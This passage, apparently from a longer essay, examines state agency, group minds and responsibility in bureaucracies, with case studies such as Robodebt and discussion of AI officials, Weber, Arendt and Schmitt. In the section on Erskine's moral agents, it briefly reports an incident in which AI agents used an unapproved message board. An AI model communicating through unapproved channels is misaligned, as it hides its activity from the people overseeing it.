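Later critics were more worried about the politics. Lomas (2005), in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, doubted that any state is the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and thought such a state would be suspect if it existed. Jacob Schiff's 2008 reply, *'Real'? As If!*, was also sceptical. Lomas's second point seems the stronger of his two, because a state that always acted with a single purpose would have suppressed a good deal of disagreement. But this is a reason to dislike such states, and it leaves open whether they exist.

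Lerner (2021), in *What's it like to be a state?*, went further than Wendt and argued for state consciousness. He drew on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) observes that the United States monitors its own condition and issues reports and criticisms of itself. Someone who thinks that human consciousness comes from physical parts exchanging information in complex ways has no obvious reason to limit consciousness to individual brains. Lerner looked in states for each of nine aspects of consciousness listed by the philosopher David Chalmers. He did not claim to know that states are conscious, but he proposed a "pragmatic" notion of state consciousness that scholars of different persuasions could use. In *Conscious States in a World of Make Believe*, a reply to his critics on the blog Duck of Minerva, he said that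 he personally preferred the "as if" version.

One of those critics, in Duck of Minerva's *A state of mind is a contagious thing*, argued that the method gets the order wrong. People see a smile because they already take the other person to be human, rather than inferring a mind from the smile. On this view, a checklist of signs could never settle whether a state is conscious. In *Awkward States*, another contributor praised the article and concluded that it was the argument for state consciousness "we deserve" but not one that scholars need.

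List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that corporations and states can be agents but argues tentatively that they are not conscious. He relies on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system work together. The people in a group are much more loosely connected than the cells of a brain. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that this conclusion is premature, because a group could in principle have the right kind of connection. Neither side can check its answer against an actual state.

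### Responsibility without a group mind

Sean Fleming thinks we can hold a state responsible without settling whether it is a person or agent in its own right. He reads Hobbes's state as a character, like Robin Hood, that others play. In a 2017 article and his book *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), he builds a modern theory of responsibility on that reading.

In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming describes three sides of political representation: subjects authorise representatives, those representatives act in the name of the state, and the state passes the benefits and burdens back to its subjects. If a British minister signs a trade agreement, the signature counts as Britain's because he had authority to sign for it, whether or not Britain has intentions of its own. The agreement outlasts his time in office, just as a king's treaty outlasts the king on Hobbes's theory.

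Fleming drops Hobbes's belief that authorisation is unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable. In his view, a government speaks for the state if a substantial number of subjects accept it as legitimate, and a state survives as long as an unbroken line of representatives speaks for it. He thinks Poland and Ethiopia continued to exist for years after foreign powers had annexed all their territory, because people with authority still acted in their names.

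Fleming does not claim that the results of state responsibility are fair. Young Greeks suffered for loans that governments took out before they could vote, and Iraqis had to pay for a war that a dictator started. By the standards people apply to one another, this looks like guilt by association. Fleming calls state responsibility tragic but thinks it can be legitimate in politics under certain conditions.

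Lechner, in *Lechner on Leviathan on a Leash*, objects that Fleming has kept the wrong part of Hobbes's theory, since a family or a tribe can have a representative too. In her view, what makes the state special is the covenant, by which people transfer rights and set up a system of law that creates rights nobody had before. Fleming, in *Reply to Critics*, accepts that his account of authority owes as much to Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the philosopher Bernard Williams as to Hobbes. But he denies neglecting authority, since on his theory only authorisation separates a representative from an impostor. This answers the charge of neglect but does not fully explain what distinguishes a state from a tribe with a spokesman. To explain that, Fleming would probably have to point to the size of the burdens that a state can impose.

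Rilla argues that Hobbes's state is an agent, if only a fictional one. The sovereign plays the state, and that role has its own purposes. Hobbes says, for example, that if a sovereign grants a subject a liberty that would undermine his own authority, people should understand that he did not really will it. A sovereign can therefore play the state badly, and Rilla thinks this makes sense only if the state has a will that differs from his. Fleming replies that an actor can play Robin Hood badly although Robin Hood has no will. An audience knows what the part requires, and subjects can judge a king in the same way. Fleming also asks who the character would be if the state were the actor.

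Fleming's reading of Hobbes is the better one in this exchange, but Rilla's other example is harder to deal with. After the military regime of 1976–1983, Argentina's new democratic government could have said that the dictators had never had authority to act for the country. Instead it acknowledged their crimes as "state terrorism" and paid reparations. Rilla thinks this was an admission of guilt, which fits a state with intentions of its own better than a character. Fleming answers that his theory also makes the crimes Argentina's, because enough Argentines probably accepted the regime as legitimate. If only good governments could act for a state, he says, every state would be an "artificial angel". This explains why Argentina had to pay, but it explains less well why many victims wanted the state itself to confess when they could have blamed the generals alone.

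Fleming and Pettit are largely concerned with different problems. If the three-judge court finds the defendant liable by reasoning from its premises, then on Fleming's theory the ruling is the court's solely because the law authorizes the judges to make it. Predicting the court's next ruling is a different problem, and a lawyer will do better at it by studying the court's earlier commitments than by polling the judges.

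### If the judges were AI systems

Three AI systems that voted as the human judges did in the contract case would face the same choice, but the choice arises only when the votes differ. Three copies of one model that read the same file will often give the same answers, and the majority is then as consistent as the model. A court whose copies always agreed would never have to overrule its members and would act much like a single judge. Copies can still disagree, because chance plays some part in how they produce their answers or because they have read different documents. Models from three rival companies would probably disagree more, so a court made up of them would have more need of a view of its own.

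Pettit describes groups as sustained by natural persons, so he might doubt that a program's "yes" is a judgement. Wendt borrows a less demanding standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has beliefs and aims if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has them. Current AI agents probably meet that standard, at least for many tasks.

The harder requirement is that members go along with a decision when the group overrules them. The second judge has to sign an order she thinks is wrong. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whom Wendt discusses, says that members of a group accept an obligation to act on its view and may hold one another to it. Developers can train an agent to carry out a ruling it voted against. It is much less clear whether the agent has accepted an obligation, though the result for the defendant is the same. If the developers instead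 add a fourth program that reads the three votes and writes a consistent verdict, that program does the reasoning, and the other three are closer to Hobbes's counsellors.

A state could still pass Wendt's first test, intentional agency, if AI replaced its officials. He says that intentional agency does not depend on what a thing consists of, and his argument that a state's intentions outlast its officials seems to apply whoever replaces them. His second test, being a superorganism, would be harder to pass, since a superorganism is by definition a collection of living creatures. Wendt also contrasts organisms with machines, whose parts keep their identity outside the whole. A piston stays the same piston outside the car, and an AI model likewise stays the same model when it moves from the tax office to a bank. But Wendt counts a state's citizens as its members, so a country with AI officials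 could still count as a superorganism as long as its citizens kept it going, although his evidence from war would disappear if machines did the fighting.

Wendt thought most people would deny that machines could ever be persons, because a machine might become as clever as a human without feeling anything. If AI systems feel nothing, a foreign ministry staffed only by AI would lack the anger that Hall located in individuals, though the public might still supply it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious, and that developers will have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before anybody finds out.

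Fleming's theory changes least, because Britain would still owe its debts as long as somebody with authority acted for it. Whether a program could fill that role is a separate legal question.

### Erskine's three kinds of moral agent

An agent is not necessarily answerable for what it does. A fox pursues its aims cleverly, but we don't blame it for killing hens. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, reserves the term "moral agent" for something that can understand moral requirements, reflect on its reasons and act accordingly, so that others can sensibly give it duties and blame it for failing in them. She thinks scholars of international relations (IR) have assumed that states are agents without asking what follows from that.

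Erskine distinguishes three kinds of moral agent. Most adult human beings are flesh-and-blood moral agents. An organisation is an institutional moral agent if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a way of reaching decisions that some or all of them may reject, and the means to carry those decisions out, and if it lasts over time and thinks of itself as a unit. Most states and large companies qualify. A failed state does not, and neither does an informal group such as the G7, which has no formal structure for making decisions. Synthetic moral agents would be machines that met the same standard, and she holds that none exists.

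Her reason is that current machines lack what she calls reflexive autonomy. The Phalanx, a naval gun system, can find, track and destroy a target without human help, and its makers call it autonomous. But its aims remain those of the people who built and programmed it. A machine's acts would be its own only if it could evaluate and revise the instructions that guide it, and so choose to act differently for its own reasons.

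Human beings may not meet this demanding standard. Nobody chooses her upbringing, and few people revise their basic values more than slightly. Since Erskine wrote, AI agents have also become much better at reviewing their own plans. In the July 2026 incident that METR investigated, agents used a message board that nobody had approved. But departing from instructions does not show that the agents judged them, since a faulty machine departs from its instructions too. Erskine's conclusion about present systems seems right, but it may become difficult to say what evidence would overturn it.

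Erskine also distinguishes what an agent owes from what others owe to it. Human beings are "moral patients", meaning they matter for their own sake, because they can suffer. States are not, but they consist partly of people who are, so sanctions against a guilty state can wrong its population. Machines would be moral agents with no such people inside them. She warns that people very easily mistake machines for moral patients. In one test, a robot shaped like a stick insect cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time, until the colonel in charge stopped the exercise as inhumane. People who make this mistake may also wrongly see machines as responsible, and an officer may come to feel that the machine made a decision that was really his.

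In *Moral Agents, 'Living Machines', but Not People*, a conference paper of June 2026, Erskine criticises Wendt. She credits him with showing that states are agents in more than a metaphorical sense. But she thinks his slogan "states are people too" anticipated a step backwards in more recent work. That work seems to judge a defence of state agency by how closely it can show states to resemble human beings, even in being conscious. She wants a theory of agency that unapologetically includes things that are not human.

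Erskine's criticism seems sound as far as duties go, since we can say that Britain should keep a treaty without knowing whether it feels anything. But consciousness matters for the other half of her distinction. A state that could suffer would have a claim on people's concern, which Erskine says states lack, so Lerner's argument would have moral consequences if it were true.

Erskine borrowed the phrase "living machine" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for an organisation in which human beings work within a framework of rules. If AI agents took over every office, the rules would remain but the citizens would be the only living part. Such a state could probably still reach decisions, carry them out and keep its identity over time. It is less clear that it could reflect on its conduct if its officials could not question the rules they worked under. Legislators, judges or voters outside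 the offices would have to do that for it. If another country imposed sanctions, only the citizens would suffer, not the officials.

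## Bureaucracy as rule by Nobody

Weber used the phrase "living machine", which Erskine borrowed, to describe bureaucracy. In a 1918 essay on reforming German government, he compared bureaucracy to the lifeless machine in a factory and argued that both are human intelligence in a fixed form. The rules and files of an office preserve an administrator's thinking, whoever works there, much as the gears of a loom preserve an engineer's. Weber feared that the two machines together were building a "shell of bondage" in which people would one day be as powerless as the peasants of ancient Egypt.

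In *Max Weber on Social “Bureaucratization”*, Weber (1909) told a conference in Vienna that bureaucracy's technical superiority was as clear as that of machine tools over handwork. He gave his reasons in *Economy and Society*, published after his death. A bureaucracy gives each office a fixed area of work and a place in a chain of command, and staffs it with trained, salaried people who have no other job. They keep written files, so a new clerk can take over a case. They apply general rules, so a citizen can predict what they will do. A landowner who serves as an unpaid magistrate in his spare time is slower, knows less law and is more likely to favour his friends.

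Much of this superiority comes from excluding the official's personality. Weber wrote that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanised", meaning that it keeps love, hatred and other incalculable feelings out of official business. Critics of the courts had mocked the idea of a judge as an automaton that takes in pleadings and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom. Weber observed that thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come fairly close to this. Such impersonality prevents clerks from doing favours, but it also protects citizens from their grudges.

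But Weber still put a person in charge of the bureaucracy. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he said that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, then carry it out as if he agreed with it. The politician at the top must take personal responsibility for what he does and cannot pass it on. Weber complained that in Germany officials had taken the place of politicians without being trained to take responsibility.

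### No one left to ask

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, doubted that somebody was always in charge. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she argued that modern nations had come to resemble one enormous household, with administrators looking after its supposed single interest. The head of an ancient household ruled in person, but no particular person seems to rule the modern one. She called bureaucracy the last stage of government in the nation state, as absolute monarchy had been the first. She warned that rule by nobody is still rule, and can be one of the cruellest and most tyrannical kinds.

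Suppose a widow applies for a pension and the office refuses it because her marriage certificate has a misspelt name. The clerk agrees the refusal is absurd but has no power to change it. His supervisor says the ministry wrote the rule, and the ministry says it does not deal with individual cases. She is left without a pension, although none of the people she dealt with decided to refuse it.

Arendt gave her fullest definition of bureaucracy in a later book, *On Violence* (1969), as an intricate system of bureaus in which neither one man nor many can be held responsible. Political writers had traditionally defined tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself. By that definition, she argued, rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical of all, because "there is no one left who could even be asked to answer". A tyrant's subjects at least know whom to petition or overthrow. In an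 essay for The New York Review of Books, she called bureaucracy "a tyranny without a tyrant" and predicted that the more bureaucratic public life became, the more attractive people would find violence, since they would have nobody to argue with.

The prediction seems too simple. Arendt had the student revolts of the 1960s in mind, and many of the students were protesting the Vietnam War, for which they blamed presidents and generals by name. People who face an office that nobody can hold to account often give up. Her account of tyranny is stronger, though it fits some offices much better than others. In most democracies a minister answers to parliament and a court can overrule him, so the widow may eventually find somebody responsible. Arendt was describing a fully developed bureaucracy, where those routes are closed.

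Arendt had not always described bureaucracy as rule by Nobody. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains that in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* she wrote about colonial officials in India, Egypt and Algeria who governed by personal power, outside the law. Villagers knew who these officials were. Rule by Nobody begins only when the work is divided among thousands of people who each do an assigned part of it.

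### The cog in court

In 1961 Arendt went to Jerusalem to report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS lieutenant colonel who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. His lawyer called him a "tiny cog" in the machinery, and the prosecutor presented him as its motor. Arendt thought the size of the cog did not matter to a court. In the postscript to the revised edition of *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she wrote that a trial turns the cogs back into human beings. She compared a functionary who says anybody else could have done his job to a criminal who cites the crime statistics and says he did only what was statistically expected. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense* (2016) adds that a man who argues like this views his deeds from so far above that his own existence has no meaning.

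In her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Arendt also rejected the defence of obedience. She argued that children obey, but an adult who carries out a policy supports it, so the right question for Eichmann was why he had supported mass murder. The Harvard Crimson reported that she also criticised the idea of collective guilt, which she called a "whitewash" for the individuals who were actually guilty.

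Arendt's account of bureaucracy as rule by Nobody seems to conflict with her view that the court was right to hang Eichmann. If nobody in a bureaucracy can be held responsible, the court should not have hanged him. She answered that rule by Nobody is a proper subject for political science, but that a court can consider it only as a circumstance of the crime, as it might consider a thief's poverty.

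That answer separates the two subjects without quite reconciling them. The two claims are consistent if rule by Nobody means that the people under the system cannot call anyone to account, whether or not anyone in it is guilty. No deportee in 1942 could have made Eichmann justify himself. The judges could do so in 1961 because Germany had lost the war and Israeli agents had abducted him from Argentina. Even so, "no one left" in *On Violence* is an exaggeration.

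But a court can convict a person only for what he did knowingly, or at least carelessly. Suppose one clerk copies addresses from a register, another orders buses and a third draws up a timetable, and none of them has any reason to suspect what the others' work is for. If the whole crime consisted of such contributions, the court might find no one guilty, and nothing Arendt says about cogs rules this out.

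Eichmann was not a clerk who merely followed orders. Not in the Heavens' *The Banality of Evil* (2014) argues that Arendt's "astonishing conclusion" that he had no criminal motives helped to play down the killers' guilt as merely bureaucratic. The historian Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on the notes and interviews he produced in Argentina in the 1950s, long before he needed a defence. In them he boasted that he had been no ordinary recipient of orders, and regretted that the killing was incomplete. In 1944 he went to Budapest, and in about eight weeks his staff and the Hungarian police deported more than 400,000 Jews. When Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted to halt deportations later that year, Eichmann resisted.

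The historian Christopher Browning concluded that Arendt had identified an important type of person but picked the wrong example. That seems fair. The objection damages her portrait of Eichmann but not her argument about responsibility, because a zealot is easier to convict than an official who merely carries out orders. His trial is therefore poor evidence about rule by Nobody, and offices with less fanatical staff are a better test.

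### Many hands

Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by Nobody. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson gave a more exact account in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials each contribute a little to a government's decisions, in different ways, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this "the problem of many hands".

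He rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility. The first, Weber's, is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person may not have known about the decision and could not have checked everything. Resignation can also become a ritual. In January 2021 the whole Dutch cabinet resigned because the tax office had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The ministers stayed on as caretakers, and the prime minister's party won the election two months later. The second is to blame everyone in the organisation, which repeats the injustice that Innocent IV tried to prevent when he forbade judges to excommunicate a whole college.

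Thompson would judge each official's responsibility individually. An official is responsible if something he did or failed to do contributed to the outcome and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. His contribution need not have been decisive, so "somebody else would have done it" is no excuse. Ignorance excuses him only if nobody could have expected him to know better.

Suppose a ministry licenses a ferry that later sinks. An inspector reported rust in the hull, but his manager cut that passage from the report to shorten it. A lawyer confirmed that the papers were in order, and the minister signed. The inspector is not to blame, unless he learned that his warning had been removed and kept quiet. The manager is responsible, and more so if he understood that rust was dangerous. The lawyer's responsibility depends on whether safety was part of her job, and the minister's on whether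 he had any reason to doubt what he signed. It would be wrong to say that nobody was responsible, though none of these people is a murderer.

The weak point is ignorance, because the more finely an organisation divides its work, the less each official knows. In later work, Thompson suggested giving particular people the duty to oversee an organisation's design, so that somebody would be at fault if the organisation kept its members ignorant.

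### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and other benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, which Australians soon called Robodebt, to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. A computer program compared the income people had reported to the department with tax office records. Those records usually covered a whole year, so the program divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

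Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing and correctly receives $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in all.

| | What happened | What averaging implied |
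|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The year's income and the division are both correct, but she does not owe the $5,850. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but people often claim unemployment benefit because their earnings have stopped. If she did not reply to the department's letter, or could not find her old payslips, the system raised the debt against her.

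The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had collected about $751 million. The scheme collapsed after the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers testified about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

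Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated how this had happened. Employees of the department had devised the scheme and put it to two ministers in February 2015, according to the passages of her report that North Coast Voices reproduced. One was Scott Morrison, later prime minister, who said officials had told him that this use of averaging was established practice. Holmes rejected that evidence as untrue and found that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison has disputed her findings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no change in the law was necessary.

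Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, did nothing of substance when she learned of information pointing to the illegality. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reported that Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide it, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that she criticised the Ombudsman's office, which was supposed to oversee the department. She put her recommendations for further action against individuals in a sealed chapter. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

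These findings fit Thompson's test well because they concern what particular people did, what they knew and what they ought to have asked. Very few of those people had calculated a debt. In a passage from her preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" for that purpose, which anyone could have discovered by doing the sums by hand.

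So there were people responsible for Robodebt's harm, not a Nobody, but the scheme hid them, partly by removing the staff who used to come between the formula and the claimant. Averaging was older than the scheme, but officers had previously checked discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. They had handled about 20,000 such cases a year, while the automated system reached about 20,000 a week. An officer with the woman's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing. Early letters did not include the telephone number of the team responsible.

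People who appealed often won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, a tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging while the scheme continued. The department generally accepted these rulings one at a time and did not appeal to the higher tier, whose decisions are public. A claimant could therefore have her own debt overturned without reaching anyone who had to defend the formula. Holmes reached those officials with the help of legal powers to compel evidence, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 government documents. For about four years, the people who received the letters were in much the position that Arendt described, although there were officials responsible for the scheme.

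### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls arrangements like this "accountability sinks". An organisation makes a decision by rule, so that staff who deal with the public cannot change it and complaints never reach the people who could. In one of his examples, from 1999, staff of the airline KLM at Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers and government rules required their destruction. The staff had followed the policy, and whoever wrote it had not been thinking of such a case.

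Davies proposes that people are accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This works well for the call-centre worker who answered Robodebt calls and could change nothing, but less well for people who have given away the power to change a decision. A minister who signs a contract for a system that nobody in his department can alter reduces his own control and therefore, on Davies's principle, his accountability. Thompson's test gives the better result here, because signing the contract was an act that contributed to the harm.

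An accountability sink can be useful. Weber's clerk is one because he cannot make exceptions, which protects citizens from favouritism and him from threats. A sink becomes dangerous when no one is responsible for dealing with complaints about the rule itself. In Robodebt, the department had the tribunal's rulings against the formula on file but kept using it.

### Machines that learn their own rules

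The averaging formula followed exactly the rules its makers gave it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn are different. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. But a system that adjusts itself in use may follow rules that its programmer never wrote and its operator cannot read, so neither has enough control to be blamed for what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

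The Dutch tax office used a system of this kind. It learned from past cases which benefit claims looked risky, and it treated foreign nationality as one sign of risk. If Robodebt had worked the same way, it might have learned to pursue people with irregular jobs without any official proposing it.

Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap opens depends on how humans choose to develop and use machines. People can decide that whoever deploys a system answers for its results, as owners already answer for their dogs. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility comes in several forms, and that when one does not apply, another usually does. A company may owe an explanation and a remedy even if none of its staff deserves punishment. John Danaher was less reassuring in *Robots, Law and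 the Retribution Gap* (2016). He thought people would still want someone to punish, and might pick somebody who did not deserve it.

Johnson's reply answers most cases. An official who releases a learning system without testing it on people with irregular earnings is at fault for the missing test, even if he could not have predicted the particular error. The Dutch officials could at least have withheld nationality from the program. A gap in responsibility does remain for errors that nobody could have foreseen even with all reasonable care, but the same gap exists when a well-maintained bridge collapses. The state can still owe compensation, because the system's decisions count as the state's whether or not an official was at fault. Matthias's gap would become serious if unforeseeable errors were common, or if officials could claim that every error was unforeseeable.

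Recent writers have applied Arendt's terms to AI in government. Irimia and Foster, in *Rule by Algorithm*, place it in a long line of stories about dreadful offices, from Dickens's Circumlocution Office to Kafka's castle. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil*, make the stronger claim that government by algorithm reproduces features of totalitarian rule, because it displaces personal judgement, spreads moral responsibility thinly and reduces people to categories. They say technocratic governments do this by procedure, where totalitarian ones used terror.

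Robodebt shows all three features. But Weber found much the same ones in ordinary offices before totalitarian states existed, so they may be common to bureaucracy in general. The comparison also understates the difference between terror and procedure, since Robodebt's victims could take the government to court and win.

Kingsmith (2026) argues in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm* that generative AI breaks with earlier automation. Older systems classified citizens, whereas generative AI shapes the information on which they act, and its opacity destroys the public's ability to demand answers. Robodebt is a reason not to put too much weight on opacity, because its formula was simple and officials still kept it going for years. The point about information is more troubling. A woman who receives a false debt notice at least knows that the government has acted against her. If an official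 chatbot wrongly tells her that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, and a tribunal will have no decision to overturn.

Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes that AI has been entering government in small steps, largely without the public's notice or consent. Unlike Weber's automaton and the Robodebt program, many current systems can discuss a case. An AI agent in a benefits office could listen to the woman's account of her year, explain the rule patiently and agree that it had produced a silly result. Arendt complained that a bureaucracy leaves nobody to argue with. The woman could argue with the agent for as long as she liked, but unless it could cancel the debt, or pass her complaint to an official who had to reply, she would be no better off than the widow with the misspelt certificate.

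## Carl Schmitt on the state as a neutral machine

Weber noticed that a well-ordered bureaucracy keeps working after an enemy occupies the country, and that the enemy only has to replace the top officials. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) built a theory of the modern state on much the same observation. He argued that people who think of the state as a machine come to value it only for how well it works, and that any group, whatever it believes, can then seize and use it.

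Schmitt's career makes him an awkward guide. In the 1920s he was one of the leading constitutional lawyers of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. According to the political theorist Tracy Strong's foreword to *The Concept of the Political* (2007), Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933 and published defences of its policies, some of them antisemitic. In 1936 he chaired a conference on freeing German law from "the Jewish spirit". An SS newspaper attacked him that year, and he lost most of his influence but kept his professorship in Berlin. In his 1938 book on Hobbes, he blames Jewish thinkers for ruining the modern state, so a reader has to work out how much of the argument depends on that claim.

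### The search for neutral ground

In a 1929 lecture, Schmitt said that educated Europeans had cared most about theology in the sixteenth century, metaphysics in the seventeenth, morality in the eighteenth and economics in the nineteenth. He thought people abandoned theology because they could not stop fighting over it, and looked for "natural" principles of law and morality that Catholics and Protestants could share. But each new subject became a battlefield too. National wars followed the religious ones, and then came economic wars.

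By the twentieth century many people hoped that technology would finally be neutral ground, since radio carries any kind of news and the post delivers a parcel whatever is in it. Schmitt replied that technology is "always only an instrument and weapon" and that it isn't neutral because it serves everyone. The printing press had led to a free press, whereas radio was already a monopoly and film was already censored, and nothing in the inventions themselves had determined these outcomes. For him the important question was what kind of politics would be strong enough to master the new technology.

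"Neutral" has two meanings here. A card index of citizens' addresses is neutral in that it works equally well for any government, but its results are not neutral, since it helps the government that has it against the people that government is looking for. In 1929 Schmitt denied that technology is neutral in its results. When he later called the state a "technically neutral instrument", he meant that it works equally well for anyone.

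### From Descartes's body to Hobbes's state

In a short 1937 essay on Hobbes and Descartes, Schmitt explained how the state came to look like an instrument. The essay appeared in a German legal journal and later in Portuguese as *O estado como mecanismo em Hobbes e Descartes* (2017). Descartes had described the human body as a machine with a thinking soul attached. Hobbes applied this description to the state, with the sovereign as its soul. But people had made this soul too, by a covenant and for a purpose, so in Schmitt's view it soon became another part of the machine. After that, people could think of a human being as entirely a machine, and in 1747 the French physician La Mettrie published *Man a Machine*.

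Schmitt's reading of Hobbes is mostly right, but the change needed less time than he allowed, because the "soul" of Hobbes's automaton was only a source of motion from the start.

Schmitt developed the argument in his 1938 book, translated into English as *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes* (1996). He called the state "the first product of the age of technology". In a passage reproduced by the blog From the New World, he says the decisive step was conceiving of the state as a product of human calculation, and that the steam engine and the electric motor needed no further change in metaphysics.

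McCormick (1994), in *Fear, Technology, and the State*, explains that Schmitt found three Leviathans in Hobbes: a mythical monster, a person who represents everyone, and a machine. The first two could keep people in awe, but the machine, which could not, gradually replaced them. People judge a town's waterworks by whether water comes out of the taps, and it serves a Catholic mayor and a communist one alike. Schmitt thought that people had come to see the state in the same way, as something that "either functions or does not function". They accepted laws, whatever the content, because the state had issued them in the proper form, and the lawgiver had turned into a *machina legislatoria*, a law-making machine. Liberals and communists both saw the state as a tool and disagreed about who should control it.

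### Private belief and the indirect powers

Schmitt traced the state's weakness to a concession in chapter 37 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes says there that when someone claims to have seen a miracle, subjects must publicly accept the sovereign's verdict on whether it happened, but may privately believe or disbelieve it, "because thought is free". Schmitt called this a "barely visible crack" in the theory. He argued that once people had a private sphere that the sovereign did not command, they began to think it more important than the public one, and the state kept their outward obedience but lost their loyalty.

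Churches had always competed with the state for loyalty. In the nineteenth century political parties and trade unions joined them, and Schmitt called all of these "indirect powers". An indirect power gets people to obey it in political matters while claiming that its real business is religion, wages or private life. If a union leader calls a rail strike, the trains stop, but passengers blame the minister. Hobbes had feared corporations partly because they competed with the state for men and money. Schmitt's indirect powers go further, using elections and parliament to take over the state's machinery and turn it on one another. He compared this to the parties slaughtering the Leviathan and cutting slices from its flesh.

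Schmitt had some reason for this view in the Weimar Republic, where communist and fascist gangs fought in the streets and each party judged for itself who its enemies were. According to Strong, Schmitt concluded that politics cannot be made safe and that people who try to make it safe will hand the state to private interests.

### The argument without the antisemitism

In the 1938 book, Schmitt first blames Spinoza, whom he calls a liberal Jew, for widening the crack in Hobbes's theory. In McCormick's account of Schmitt's argument, Hobbes put public peace and sovereign power first and allowed individual freedom within them, while Spinoza put individual freedom first and treated peace and sovereignty as the means of securing it. Schmitt then accuses later Jewish writers of continuing Spinoza's work, among them the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn and the Prussian lawyer Friedrich Julius Stahl,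 a convert to Christianity. He suggests that they did so because, as Jews, they were hostile to a Christian state.

Schmitt's story of Jewish conspirators adds nothing to the explanation in the rest of his argument. Hobbes himself left private belief outside the sovereign's control, and anybody could have built on that. Schmitt himself mentions Freemasons and Pietists, a Protestant movement of inward devotion, as groups that flourished in the private sphere. John Locke, a Christian, argued for religious toleration in 1689 on the ground that force cannot produce belief. Stahl, one of the accused, was a conservative who spent his career defending the Prussian monarchy. Garton (2017) argues in *Leviathan Rots* that Schmitt was wrong to treat the problem as coming from outside Hobbes's theory, since it belongs to the theory and to the modern state itself. Schmitt's student Reinhart Koselleck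 later retold the history just as well without the Jewish conspirators, calling conscience an "unconquered remnant of the state of nature".

Some of Schmitt's defenders treat these antisemitic passages as camouflage for a book that secretly criticised Hitler. McCormick allows that Schmitt may have meant the Nazi regime when he described fanatics in control of an efficient machine, and the publisher of the English edition goes further, saying that the book predicted the regime's fall. The book may be partly a covert criticism of the regime, but that does not excuse the antisemitism, because Schmitt kept writing similar things in his private notebooks after 1945, when he had no censor to please.

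Without its antisemitism, Schmitt's argument is that a state that asks only for outward obedience will lose out to organised groups that have people's inner loyalty. Stanton (2010) challenges the argument's starting point, claiming that the individualism Schmitt found in Hobbes's account of conscience is an illusion. Hobbes's wording gives this some support. In chapter 42 he says that faith is "in its own nature invisible, and consequently exempted from all human jurisdiction". People cannot believe something on command, and no judge can see whether they do. Hobbes was therefore describing a limit on any ruler's power more than granting a right, and he still let the sovereign decide which doctrines anyone might teach. If so, the weakness Schmitt identified affects every state, including those that rely on myth.

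### Did the machine image weaken the state?

When England's civil war began, nine years before *Leviathan* appeared, both sides still pictured the kingdom as a body. That image had inspired much reverence but did not prevent the war, which is partly why Hobbes turned to the automaton.

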